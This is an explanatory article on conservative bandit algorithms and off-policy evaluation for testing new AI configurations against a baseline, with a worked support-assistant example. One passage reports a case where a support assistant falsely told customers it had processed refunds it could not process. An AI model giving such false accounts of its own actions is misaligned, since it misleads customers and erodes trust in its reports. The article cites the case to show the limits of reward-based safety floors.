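# Conservative bandits and off-policy evaluation: choosing AI configurations with few live trials

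## The problem of testing new options without doing worse than the current one

Conservative bandits and off-policy evaluation are statistical methods for improving a working system at limited risk. A conservative bandit is a learning rule that tries new options on live traffic only while its total reward stays above a set fraction of what the current option would have earned. Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different way of deciding would have done. The original application of bandit methods, as Slivkins notes in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), was the design of medical trials that yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Operators of AI systems face the same problem of learning from trials while limiting harm whenever a new model appears or someone rewrites a prompt.

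A configuration is the complete setting of an AI system: its model, prompt, tools, routing rule and parameters. An operator typically has one configuration in service that works tolerably well and a few others that might work better. Only one configuration handles each request, so the operator sees how that one did but not how the others would have done. To learn that, the operator has to try an alternative on real customers.

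Most such trials do not produce a better version. At the streaming company Spotify, only about 12% of A/B tests (live comparisons in which chance decides which version a user gets) end in a shipped improvement, according to the company's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*. On the podcast The Experimentation Edge, Pedro Tabacof, a machine-learning scientist at the customer-support company Fin, guessed 20 to 30% for his company but said nobody there really tracks it. The two figures may not count the same things. Even so, an operator with four untested alternatives would be wise to expect most of them to be no better than the current option.

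### The bandit setting

The multi-armed bandit is named after a gambler facing several slot machines that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version, a learner has K options, also called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one option and collects a reward between 0 and 1. For a support assistant, a round is one customer request, an option is a configuration, and the simplest reward is 1 for a solved request and 0 for a failure. Each option a has a mean reward μ(a), its long-run average, which is unknown to the learner and constant in the basic model. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean reward is the probability that the configuration solves a request.

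Turning a conversation into that number is hard. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists sparse and noisy feedback as a major obstacle to using bandits in language-model systems. Fin, a company whose support assistant has the same name, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms it or if no human had to step in afterwards. The second criterion is an inference, since the customer may simply have left. Some methods don't address this problem. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025), for example, treats the choice among several language models as a bandit problem and assumes reliable user feedback and a fixed set of models. The reward can also combine goals, as in MetaLLM, a method described in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026)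 that scores a model by a combination of accuracy and cost.

The learner sees only the reward of the option it picked, so it has to use some rounds to gather information. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that the greedy strategy, which always picks whatever looks best so far, fails in this setting. Under this strategy, a good configuration that happens to fail on its first request may never be tried again.

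The learner often has some information about a request before choosing an option, such as the request's language or the product it concerns. This information is called the context. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each option in each context. For example, one policy might always use the current configuration, and another might send billing questions to the larger model 90% of the time. The baseline is the option or policy now in use, whose performance the operator already accepts.

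The usual score for a learner is its regret, the reward it loses compared with choosing the best option every time:

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ* is the mean reward of the best option and a₁ to a_T are the options the learner picked in rounds 1 to T. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewrites the same quantity by multiplying each option's gap to the best one by the number of rounds it received, then summing over all options. A terrible option that gets ten rounds can therefore add less to this sum than a slightly inferior one that stays in use for months.

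Regret measures how far a learner falls short of the best option, which nobody knows at the start. The operator usually worries about doing worse than the baseline. A learner can have very low regret over a year and still do worse than the baseline for the whole first week.

To decide what to try, a learner needs to estimate how far off its average rewards might be. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit that holds for the true value with a stated probability. Slivkins adds a confidence radius to an option's average reward to get the upper bound and subtracts it to get the lower bound. After n trials of the option, the radius is √(2 log T / n), so quadrupling the number of trials halves it.

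The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest upper bound, which is its average reward so far plus the radius. An option can have the highest bound because it has done well, or because it has had few trials and its radius is still wide. Both are sensible reasons to pick it, but they lead to many poor choices in the early rounds. With T = 10,000 and rewards between 0 and 1, the radius is about 4.3 after one trial and still 0.43 after 100. Until the radii shrink to the size of the real differences between options, the averages have little effect on the choice, and poor options get nearly as many rounds as good ones. Later the rule picks poor options less often, and the number of rounds it gives each one grows at most in proportion to log T divided by the square of that option's gap.

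### A support assistant with four untested alternatives

Suppose a support assistant solves 80% of requests, which is realistic given Fin's self-reported rate of 76%. The operator expects 10,000 more requests and tolerates a relative loss of 5%, written as α = 0.05 in the literature. The floor is then 0.95 × 80% = 76%. Over the whole run, the baseline would solve about 8,000 requests, so the operator requires at least 7,600 in expectation. The floor also applies throughout the run, requiring 76 of the first 100 requests and 760 of the first 1,000.

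The operator could try four alternatives: a new model, a rewritten prompt, a router that sends easy-looking requests to a cheaper model, and an agent setting that allows more tool calls. These would solve 85%, 78%, 60% and 40% of requests respectively, but the operator doesn't know that.

An A/B test would split the traffic at random among the configurations and compare their solve rates. To detect the new model's five-point advantage with the usual settings (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), each configuration needs roughly 900 requests, so a test of all five takes 4,500. The average solve rate during the test is 68.6%, which gives about 3,090 solved requests, below the floor of 3,420. A more cautious test sends only 5% of the traffic to the four alternatives combined. That cannot break the floor in expectation, because the baseline would still handle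 95% of requests even if the alternatives solved nothing. But 500 requests split among four alternatives is only 125 each, so the margin of error around each solve rate is six points or more.

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem for a fictional company that can lose at most 10% of its revenue. Finding the best option takes too long when the top two are close, and stopping early gives up the possible gain. Firms with very high traffic mostly avoid this problem. Tabacof says on The Experimentation Edge that Fin's tests now collect millions of samples in a few days, and at that scale a small share of traffic is enough, which is not true for an operator with 10,000 requests.

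An offline comparison puts no customer at risk. Fin replays a few thousand past conversations through the current system and a candidate, with identical inputs, and then has people and language models grade the answers. OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025) describes the same order at Fin, then called Intercom, which started with support transcripts and then ran a live trial. In the running example, a replay would very probably expose the 40% agent setting before it reached any customer.

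Recorded conversations don't show how a customer would have reacted to a new configuration, because the customer was responding to the old one. Whether a new answer solves the request depends on what that customer would have done next. Spotify reports that its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent losses on secondary measures such as session length, crash rates or retention, none of which offline evaluation had flagged. That figure counts only changes that reached a live test, so it doesn't measure how many bad changes offline evaluation caught earlier, but it does show that many can get through. Another option is to simulate the users. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* tested how well gpt-4o-mini, now an old and small model, could predict click-through rates for headlines from real A/B tests. The raw predictions were both noisy and biased, and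 averaging more of them removes only the noise.

An unconstrained bandit learns and serves customers at the same time. If the operator ran UCB on all five configurations, its formula gives approximately these numbers, ignoring chance variation:

| Configuration | True solve rate | Share of first 100 requests | Requests out of 10,000 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 85% | 27% | 6,740 | 0 |
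| Baseline | 80% | 24% | 1,760 | 88 |
| Rewritten prompt | 78% | 23% | 1,230 | 86 |
| Router | 60% | 16% | 200 | 50 |
| Agent setting | 40% | 11% | 70 | 32 |

Over the full run the assistant solves about 8,240 requests, some 240 more than the baseline would have. But it solves only 73 of the first 100, and the running total stays under the floor for nearly 400 requests. The shortfall is small, about three requests at its worst, but only because the operator was lucky with the alternatives. If all four alternatives had solved 40% of requests, the same rule would have kept the total below the floor for about 3,200 requests, at one point by more than 50 solved requests. The operator cannot tell at the start which of these situations holds.

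### Limiting live trials and learning from logs

One remedy is to limit live exploration. In Wu and colleagues' example, the manager fears that standard bandit algorithms will experiment "wildly" at first, when the company needs revenue throughout the year and not just a good total at the end. Under their conservative rule, UCB selects an option, and the rule then checks the safety budget, which is the running surplus over the floor, to see whether the total would stay high enough even on a pessimistic estimate of that option. If it would not, the baseline handles the request. The learner still finds the better options, but later, because it uses some rounds to rebuild the surplus. For the operator with 10,000 requests, this avoids the initial period of poor results, but distinguishing close options, such as 85% and 80%, still takes hundreds of live trials.

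The other remedy is to use existing records as evidence. An operator usually has thousands of logged requests, each with the configuration that handled it and the outcome. If past choices involved some randomness and the log includes the probabilities, off-policy estimators can reweight the recorded outcomes to estimate the reward a different policy would have received. Any alternative the operator can rule out this way needs no live trials. However, a log contains outcomes only for configurations that somebody used. If every past request in the running example went to the baseline, the log contains no customer's response to the agent setting, and the operator is back to running that setting on recorded inputs and grading the answers. It makes sense to combine the two remedies because logged evidence helps the operator decide which alternatives to test in the few live trials available, and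 a floor on live reward limits the damage when that evidence misleads.

### What "safe" means here

In this literature, "safe" means "not much worse than the baseline on the chosen reward". Wu and colleagues require that, at every round, the learner's total reward so far be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have received. This constrains only the total across requests, so it is much narrower than "harmless". If the baseline gives careless answers and the reward does not reflect this, an equally careless alternative counts as safe.

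A change that Fin tried in 2024 shows the difference. The team gave the assistant the whole customer conversation instead of a summary of the problem. Tabacof recalls on The Experimentation Edge that positive feedback rose, but so did false promises. The assistant began telling customers that it had processed their refunds, which it had no means of doing at the time. A bandit rewarded for positive feedback would have favoured the new version, and a floor on that reward would not have stopped it. A separate check caught the problem, using a language model to flag answers that the source material doesn't support. Fin blocked the release and took about two months to produce a version with a higher resolution rate and fewer hallucinations than before.

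Resolution rate has the same weakness. A company can raise it by making human staff harder to reach, and Fin has held back changes that clearly improved resolution rate because the conversations had other faults, such as worse handoffs to people. A floor on an average also allows much worse results for a small group of customers, as long as the rest do well enough. An operator can make the floor cover some of these concerns by including them in the reward, for instance by scoring a false promise below an honest failure.

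## Conservative UCB: a running budget that decides when a new option may be tried

Conservative UCB, a rule from Wu and colleagues, keeps a running budget. Rounds on the baseline add to the budget, and trials of unproven options draw on it.

### The constraint and the budget

Number the baseline 0 and the alternatives 1 to K, and let n be the total number of rounds. Write μᵢ for the mean reward of option i and μ(I_s) for the mean reward of whichever option handles round s. The constraint is then

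μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(I_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t  for every t from 1 to n

The terms on the left are mean rewards, not outcomes, so bad luck does not count as a violation. A baseline that solves 80% of requests will solve fewer than 76 of its first 100 about 13% of the time and still satisfy the constraint. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) states the same limitation for a newer version, in which the operator can also start with an external reserve.

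The safety budget is the left side minus the right side:

Z_t = μ(I₁) + … + μ(I_t) − (1 − α)·μ₀·t

A baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget. A round on option i changes it by μᵢ − (1 − α)μ₀, so only options with a mean below the floor reduce it. For the support assistant, with μ₀ = 0.80 and α = 0.05, each request on the baseline adds 0.04. A request on the new model (85%) would add 0.09, and one on the agent setting (40%) would subtract 0.36.

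### How the rule chooses

The learner doesn't know the true budget because it doesn't know the alternatives' means. It works with a lower confidence bound on the budget instead, and goes through four steps in each round:

1. For each alternative, it computes upper and lower confidence bounds from the m trials so far, with a radius of √(ψ(m)/m), where ψ grows very slowly with m. It replaces a negative lower bound with zero. For the baseline, whose mean is known, both bounds equal μ₀.
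2. It picks the option with the highest upper bound as the candidate, exactly as UCB would.
3. It computes what the budget would be after this round if every past trial and the candidate were worth only their lower bounds.
4. If the result is zero or more, the candidate handles the request. Otherwise the baseline does.

Wu and colleagues give ψ(m) = 2 log(Km³/δ) as a simple choice, where δ is the accepted probability that at least one confidence interval ever fails. They also give a more complicated formula for practical use, which produces narrower intervals.

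At the start, the lower bound of every alternative is zero, so a trial reduces the budget by 0.76, the amount by which the floor rises in one round. Nineteen baseline requests add 19 × 0.04 = 0.76 to the budget, so the first trial can take place at request 20. In general, the first trial comes at round 1/α whatever the baseline's mean, because (t − 1)μ₀ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t holds exactly when t ≥ 1/α.

While all the lower bounds are zero, the rule runs one trial in every 20 requests. This is the same 5% of traffic as in the cautious A/B test described earlier, and it is safe for the same reason. But the share grows as evidence comes in. Once an option's lower bound reaches 0.50, another trial of it takes 0.26 from the budget, which is what six and a half baseline requests add. Once the lower bound passes 0.76, further trials add to the budget. The rule also revalues past trials in every round, so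 if an option turns out well, the budget regains some of what was deducted for its early trials.

If the operator doesn't know the baseline's mean exactly, the learner estimates it with a confidence interval, like any other mean. It uses the interval's upper bound to set the floor, because a better baseline means a higher floor. If the baseline has handled at least (1 − α)t of the t rounds, the constraint holds whatever the mean is. Wu and colleagues show that not knowing μ₀ raises one constant in their regret bound from 6 to 7 and leaves the rest unchanged.

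### A limit on lost reward, not on bad trials

The constraint doesn't directly limit how many customers get a bad configuration. Suppose that only the baseline and one worse option, with mean μᵢ, have run up to round t, and that the worse option handled N of the t rounds. The constraint requires

N·μᵢ + (t − N)·μ₀ ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t

Subtracting μ₀t from both sides and rearranging gives

N ≤ αμ₀t / (μ₀ − μᵢ)

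The closer an option is to the baseline, the more trials the constraint allows. It does not limit trials of options at or above the floor.

| Option | True solve rate | Change in budget per trial | Baseline requests to pay for it | Largest share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 85% | +0.09 | 0 | no limit |
| Rewritten prompt | 78% | +0.02 | 0 | no limit |
| Router | 60% | −0.16 | 4 | 20% |
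| Agent setting | 40% | −0.36 | 9 | 10% |
| An option that solves nothing | 0% | −0.76 | 19 | 5% |

The agent setting could therefore handle 1,000 of the 10,000 requests without breaking the constraint. It would solve 400 of them, where the baseline would have solved 800. Conservative UCB would normally stop choosing it long before that, because the upper bound of such a poor option falls below those of the other options after a few dozen trials. This early stop comes from the UCB rule rather than the constraint.

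It doesn't spread the bad trials over time either. After 9,000 baseline requests the budget is 360, which allows 1,000 consecutive trials of the agent setting. Gains from a good option can also offset bad trials, since four requests on the new model make up for one on the agent setting.

The total allowance grows in proportion to traffic. At α = 0.05, the operator accepts a loss of up to 400 solved requests in 10,000, and up to 40,000 in a million. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of fractional constraints. *SHPRR* (2026) instead uses a fixed loss budget and enforces it at every trial. An operator who can state the largest acceptable loss in absolute terms may find a fixed budget easier to defend than a percentage.

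### Saving first or saving as you go

BudgetFirst, a simpler algorithm that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, plays only the baseline until the budget covers the largest total loss that UCB could plausibly incur over all n rounds. It then runs UCB without further checks. The loss it has to cover is of order √(Kn log(log n/δ)), and the waiting time is that amount divided by αμ₀.

For the support assistant, with δ = 0.05 and the unstated constant set to 1, the loss to cover is about 457 solved requests. Each baseline request adds 0.04 to the budget, so covering that loss takes about 11,400 baseline requests. The operator has only 10,000 requests, so BudgetFirst would never try a new option.

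Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this waiting time is much longer than necessary. After m rounds a good learner has lost at most about C√m against the best option, where C depends on the number of options. But the floor is lower than the best option's mean. If the baseline falls short of the best option by Δ₀, the floor falls short of it by Δ₀ + αμ₀, and the learner gains that much leeway in every round. The shortfall against the floor is therefore at most

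C√m − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)·m

This expression rises at first and then falls, and its peak does not depend on n. With constants set to 1 and logarithms left out, the formula gives about 1,100 baseline requests for the support assistant. After that, the operator could run UCB unchecked indefinitely. But the calculation requires Δ₀, the amount by which the best alternative beats the baseline, and an operator who already knew that would have little left to learn.

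Conservative UCB doesn't need to know Δ₀, because it saves and spends in turns. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

Here n is the number of rounds, K the number of alternatives, α the tolerated loss, μ₀ the baseline's mean, and L = ψ(n) a factor that grows at most logarithmically with n. The first term is UCB's regret without any constraint, and the second is the regret added by the safety constraint. BudgetFirst instead multiplies the regret from learning by 1/(αμ₀), which is 25 in the example. To guarantee the constraint in expectation as well, the operator can set δ = 1/n and run the rule with a slightly smaller α, here 0.0499 instead of 0.05.

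The safety constraint adds a limited amount of regret because UCB makes a limited number of bad trials. With valid intervals, it tries an option at most about 4L/Δᵢ² times, where Δᵢ is the option's gap to the best one. These trials use a limited amount of budget, so the learner needs a limited number of baseline rounds to cover them. Each of those rounds adds Δ₀ to the regret, so the constraint adds almost no regret if the baseline is already close to the best option. Yang and colleagues reflect this in a sharper bound that multiplies the safety term by Δ₀/(Δ₀ + αμ₀) and leaves out logarithms. That factor is 0.56 for the support assistant, and it would be 0.11 if the new model were only half a point better than the baseline.

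These formulas describe how losses grow and are a poor guide to a short run. With the narrower intervals and constants set to 1, the two terms come to about 670 and 1,130 for the support assistant, while an operator who never left the baseline would lose only 500. At a million requests, the terms are about 6,900 and 1,200, well below the 50,000 lost by staying on the baseline, so the guarantee starts to be useful.

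### The lowest possible price

No cleverer rule can avoid the extra cost in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm that satisfies the constraint, there are some mean rewards for which its regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5·αμ₀)  and  √(Kn)/7.2

The constants are rounded. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to constants and the logarithmic factor. The proof compares a situation in which every alternative is worse than the baseline by some small Δ with situations in which one of them is better by Δ. To tell these apart, the learner needs at least 1/(4Δ²) trials of each alternative. If all K alternatives are worse, each trial loses Δ relative to the baseline, for a total loss of at least K/(4Δ). For a small enough Δ, this exceeds the loss the constraint allows.

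In the example, the two lower limits are about 2 solved requests (the safety term) and 28. The safety term is larger only when α is below about 0.35%. At α = 5%, the theorem does not rule out methods that lose far fewer solved requests than Conservative UCB.

If α is of order 1/n, the total allowed loss αμ₀n stays constant however long the run is. With α = 1/10,000, the support assistant could lose 0.8 of a solved request over the whole run, and its first trial would come at request 10,000, the last one. More generally, Lattimore showed in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that an algorithm whose worst-case regret against one option is B must have worst-case regret of order nK/B or more against some other option. If B is constant, the regret against the other option grows in proportion to n, so the learner can miss a better option for the entire run. If α shrinks more slowly, as n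 to the power −a with a between 0 and 1, learning remains possible, but the extra regret from the safety constraint can grow as fast as n to the power a.

### When rewards follow no stable pattern

Everything so far assumes that each option has a fixed mean. In the adversarial setting, the alternatives' rewards can follow any sequence, including one designed to defeat the learner. Past averages then don't predict future rewards, so confidence bounds on means are no use. Wu and colleagues' method for this setting adds up the rewards received so far and assumes that the next trial will earn zero. If the total would still reach the floor, a standard adversarial bandit algorithm chooses the option. Otherwise, the method uses the baseline for that round.

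The safety term in the regret is now of order KL²/(αμ₀)². For the support assistant, 1/(αμ₀)² is 625, compared with 25 before. Wu and colleagues left open whether the problem is that much harder or whether a better algorithm or analysis would reduce the term.

Later work on adversarial bandits has mostly pursued the stricter goal of a loss against the baseline that hardly grows with the number of rounds. Lattimore's result shows that if the baseline always uses one option, no learner can achieve this and still find better options. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) avoids this limit by requiring the baseline to give every option some positive probability. Its algorithm mixes the baseline with a learner and restarts with a larger share for the learner whenever the baseline does badly on the estimated rewards. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the method to rewards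 that arrive late and proves that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better under the same safety requirement.

To get this guarantee, the operator has to accept a worse baseline in advance. If the support assistant's baseline sent 1% of requests to each of the four alternatives, its solve rate would drop from 80% to about 79.4%, and "no worse than the baseline" would mean no worse than that lower rate.

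### What the caution costs in simulations

Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with mean 0.5, one better option with mean 0.6 and three worse ones with mean 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each data point. They varied α over a fixed horizon of 10,000 rounds, then varied the horizon with α fixed at 0.1. As α approached zero, the regret of Conservative UCB rose well above that of UCB. At α = 0.1, Conservative UCB did nearly as well as UCB once the horizon was long enough. Knowing the baseline's mean in advance made little difference.

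Wu and colleagues also ran Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm from Lattimore that favors the baseline but keeps no budget. Like UCB, it chooses the option with the highest upper bound, but it first subtracts a fixed handicap from each bound. With their settings for 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the handicap is about 0.014 for the baseline and 0.028 for the alternatives, far too small to prevent early exploration. Unbalanced MOSS had much lower regret than Conservative UCB, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds and met it only in the last round. The theoretical lower bound on regret is the same whether the constraint must hold in every round or only at the end, but in practice the end-only requirement clearly allows lower regret. An operator who only needs the annual total to stay above the floor therefore has no reason to enforce the constraint every day.

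The simulated problem is mild because the four alternatives have an average mean of 0.45, exactly the floor at α = 0.1, so a learner that divided its trials evenly among them would stay on the floor in expectation. Much of the extra regret at that setting must therefore come from the learner's uncertainty about the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* by giving Conservative UCB the true means for its budget check and nothing else. Its regret fell almost to that of UCB, so the constraint itself added very little regret in their simulation, and most of the extra regret came from the loose lower bounds.

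The support assistant shows the same effect. With the narrower intervals, δ = 0.05 and no chance variation, the formulas give approximately these results:

| Rule | Requests on the baseline | Solved out of 10,000 | Above the floor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 10,000 | 8,000 | yes |
| Conservative UCB | 3,430 | 8,220 | yes |
| UCB with the same intervals | 0 | 8,380 | no |

UCB does better here than in the earlier table because the intervals are narrower and it knows the baseline's mean. The safety constraint reduces the number of solved requests by about 160. Conservative UCB needs nearly 1,500 requests to complete its first 100 trials. Roughly 40 of those trials go to the new model, 30 to the prompt, 20 to the router and 10 to the agent setting. Their true shortfall is about 2.5 solved requests, which some 60 baseline requests would have covered. The rule uses almost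 1,400 baseline requests because it must value the trials at their lower bounds. After about 4,700 requests, it no longer needs the baseline.

Garcelon and colleagues made two changes to reduce this waste. Their algorithm, built for requests with context, puts a single confidence bound on the total reward from all trials, so that errors on different options can partly cancel. When the UCB candidate fails the budget check, the algorithm also looks for another option that passes before falling back on the baseline. They could not prove a better rate of regret, but their algorithm beat earlier ones in their experiments on synthetic and real-world problems.

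Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, dropped the lower bounds from the budget check. Their rule adds up the rewards received so far and counts the next trial's reward as zero, as in Wu and colleagues' adversarial version. The extra regret then doesn't grow with the number of rounds. In simulations with 24 to 144 alternatives, a baseline mean of 0.7 and α between 0.05 and 0.15, their method had significantly lower regret than Conservative UCB over 50 runs. For the support assistant, the same check would need only about 80 baseline requests.

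Their guarantee also covers actual rewards rather than means, and it holds with certainty. But it requires a baseline whose reward is known and constant, or at least never falls to zero. A support assistant that fails on 20% of requests doesn't qualify. An operator could still use the check without that certainty, and I think most would prefer this to waiting 1,500 requests for 100 trials.

How much regret a safety constraint adds depends on the problem. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) simulated learners that offer two items at a time and observe only which one wins. In two experiments, learners without the constraint started at or fell to around 0.85 of the baseline's performance and stayed below the floor for roughly the first 100 and 190 rounds. The conservative versions avoided this but had 1.39 and 2.69 times as much regret.

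### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) warns that conservative methods differ in their constraints and in the feedback they need, so users have to check a method's assumptions before relying on its guarantee. Conservative UCB makes three assumptions that matter for AI configurations.

The first assumption is that mean rewards stay the same. They can change when a provider updates a model without changing its name, or when a product launch brings in harder questions. The learner averages over all past trials, so an option's good results from spring can still count toward the budget in autumn, after the option has become worse.

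Mean rewards also have to be non-negative, because the rule treats zero as the worst an untested option can do. An operator who wants to punish false promises might score a solved request 1, an honest failure 0 and a false promise −1. An option that made only false promises would then reduce the budget by 1.76 per trial, more than twice what the rule sets aside. The operator can fix this by rescaling the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, but this also loosens the floor. A baseline that solves 80% of requests and makes no false promises now has a mean of 0.9. With α = 0.05 the floor is 0.855, which an option without false promises can meet by solving only 71% of requests. To keep the old floor of 76%, the operator has to lower α to about 0.022.

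Finally, all the confidence intervals have to be valid in every round, except with probability δ. Wu and colleagues' formulas assume independent noise. If one outage or one customer with fifty similar tickets affects many trials, those trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and the intervals come out too narrow. The budget check then approves trials based on lower bounds that are too high.

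## Conservative bandits when the best option depends on the request, and other forms of the constraint

Conservative UCB assumes each option has a single mean reward, but a configuration often does well on some requests and badly on others. Suppose half the support assistant's requests are account questions and half are technical. The baseline solves 90% of the account questions and 70% of the technical ones, while the new model solves 80% and 90%. Their averages are still 80% and 85%, so Conservative UCB would eventually send every request to the new model. A policy that kept the baseline for account questions and used the new model for technical ones would solve 90%.

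*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the conservative constraint to cases where the best option depends on the request. Its algorithm, CLUCB (conservative linear UCB), learns which option suits which request while keeping the total reward above a fraction of the baseline's.

### Estimating rewards from features

In CLUCB, a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ, represents each pairing of a request with a configuration. The mean reward of the pairing is a weighted sum of those numbers:

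mean reward = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

The unknown weights θ are the same for all requests and configurations, so a trial on one request also provides information about others.

The simplest encoding for the support assistant has ten entries, one for each combination of five configurations and two request types. The vector has a 1 for the current combination and zeros elsewhere, so θ is a list of ten solve rates. A shorter encoding has one entry for each configuration and one more for technical questions, so the learner has six weights to estimate instead of ten and needs fewer trials. But this encoding assumes that technical questions change every configuration's solve rate by the same amount. Here, technical questions lower the baseline's solve rate by 20 points and raise the new model's by 10. Given plenty of balanced data, the six-entry encoding would lead the learner to estimate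 that the new model is five points better than the baseline on both request types, and the learner would send account questions to the wrong configuration. CLUCB's guarantees assume that the linear model is correct, so they would not cover this case.

### How CLUCB decides

The learner estimates θ by regularized least squares, a regression that pulls the weights slightly toward zero. Around the estimate θ̂ it keeps a confidence ellipsoid, which contains every θ with

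(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β²

The matrix V is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past trials, where λ sets the strength of the regularization. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many trials have covered and wide in the others. Its size β grows roughly in proportion to √d and very slowly with the number of trials. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies inside the ellipsoid in every round. With the ten-entry encoding, the bounds for a combination tried n times are its estimated solve rate plus or minus β/√(λ + n), similar to those in UCB.

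Each request then goes through four steps:

1. For each configuration, the learner finds the highest mean reward that any θ in the ellipsoid allows. The configuration with the highest value is the candidate.
2. It finds the θ in the ellipsoid that gives the lowest total reward for all past trials and the candidate together, and adds the baseline's known mean rewards for the rounds on which the baseline ran.
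3. It compares this total with (1 − α) times what the baseline alone would have earned on the same requests.
4. If the total is at least that high, the candidate handles the request and the learner updates the ellipsoid. Otherwise the baseline handles it.

The floor depends on which requests arrived. Each technical question raises it by 0.665 (95% of 70%), and each account question raises it by 0.855 (95% of 90%).

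CLUCB can wait even longer than Conservative UCB before its first trial. Before any trial, the only limit on θ is that its length is at most some bound B. With ten solve rates of at most 1, B is √10, or about 3.2, so the worst case for the first trial is a reward of −3.2, even though no request can produce a reward that low. The first trial then comes at about request 100. Replacing the negative value with zero, as Conservative UCB does, would move the first trial up to request 20.

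### A price that does not grow with the horizon

On trial rounds CLUCB makes the same choices as ordinary linear UCB, so its regret splits into two parts:

regret of CLUCB ≤ regret of linear UCB on the trial rounds + n_b·Δ_h

Here n_b is the number of baseline rounds, and Δ_h is the most that the baseline falls short of the best option on any request. The first part is of order d√T·log T over T rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that n_b stays below a limit that does not depend on T. Leaving out constants and squared logarithms, the limit is

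d² / [αr_l·(Δ_l + αr_l)]

where r_l is the baseline's lowest mean reward on any request and Δ_l is its smallest gap to the best option. (Their printed theorem lacks the factor αr_l in the denominator, but the last step of the proof contains it.)

The limit exists because a good learner's losses grow more slowly than its leeway against the floor, which is also why the waiting time that Yang and colleagues calculated is fixed. Their argument requires only a bound on the learner's regret, so it also covers linear UCB. Replacing their constant C with d gives the limit above.

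Doubling the number of features quadruples the limit. Halving α roughly doubles it if the baseline is clearly worse than the best option on every request, and quadruples it if the baseline is the best option on some requests. The baseline's gap has opposing effects on the limit, because a larger Δ_l reduces the number of baseline rounds while a larger Δ_h increases the reward lost in each one.

The support assistant is an unfavorable case. The baseline is the best option for account questions, so Δ_l = 0, and αr_l is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. With ten features, the formula gives about 82,000 baseline requests, even without the proof's leading constant of 114. For an operator with 10,000 requests, the theorem still guarantees the total stays above the floor, but it doesn't guarantee the learner will ever stop relying on the baseline.

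Kazerouni and colleagues present the fixed limit as an improvement on Wu and colleagues' bound, whose safety term grows logarithmically with the horizon T. This is true for a fixed δ, but the limit contains log(1/δ), so setting δ = 1/T to get a guarantee in expectation makes the limit depend on T again.

All this assumes the operator knows the baseline's mean reward on each request. If not, a second version of the algorithm estimates it from all rounds, including baseline rounds, and checks the constraint using a low estimate of the learner's reward and a high estimate of the baseline's. The operator must still supply a lower limit r_l on the baseline's mean reward in advance. The denominator of the safety term becomes (αr_l)². The support assistant's denominator does not change, because Δ_l is already zero.

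In simulations, Kazerouni and colleagues used 100 options with four features each and made the tenth-best option the baseline. Across 1,000 runs, CLUCB satisfied the constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds at every α they tried. Linear UCB violated it in a significant number of those rounds, especially when α was small. By round 40,000, CLUCB's average regret per round was approaching that of linear UCB, and the gap shrank faster when α was larger. The simulated rewards were exactly linear, so these results don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

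### Less pessimistic checks

CLUCB's worst-case check subtracts a margin for uncertainty that grows with √(dm), where d is the number of features and m is the number of trials. Garcelon and colleagues instead use a single bound on total reward, with a margin that grows only with √m. They take the rewards that past trials earned and subtract an allowance for luck. This allowance doesn't depend on d, because the learner already has the total and doesn't need to reconstruct it from θ. Only the candidate's reward still needs a lower bound from the ellipsoid, and they replace that bound with zero if it is negative.

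After 100 trials spread evenly over the combinations, CLUCB would subtract about 72 solved requests for the support assistant with the ten-entry encoding, and the newer check would subtract about 35. These figures assume λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and the largest noise possible for rewards between 0 and 1. It takes more than 900 baseline requests to make up the difference.

Du and colleagues apply their constraint to realized rewards, so their check makes no allowance for luck. This may be the more natural promise for an operator who reports solved requests to a manager. It is much stricter than a constraint on expected rewards at the start, but almost the same later. Over 100 requests, chance alone typically moves the baseline's total by about 4 solved requests, which is as much as the 5% tolerance allows. Over 10,000 requests, chance moves the total by about 40, and the tolerance is 400.

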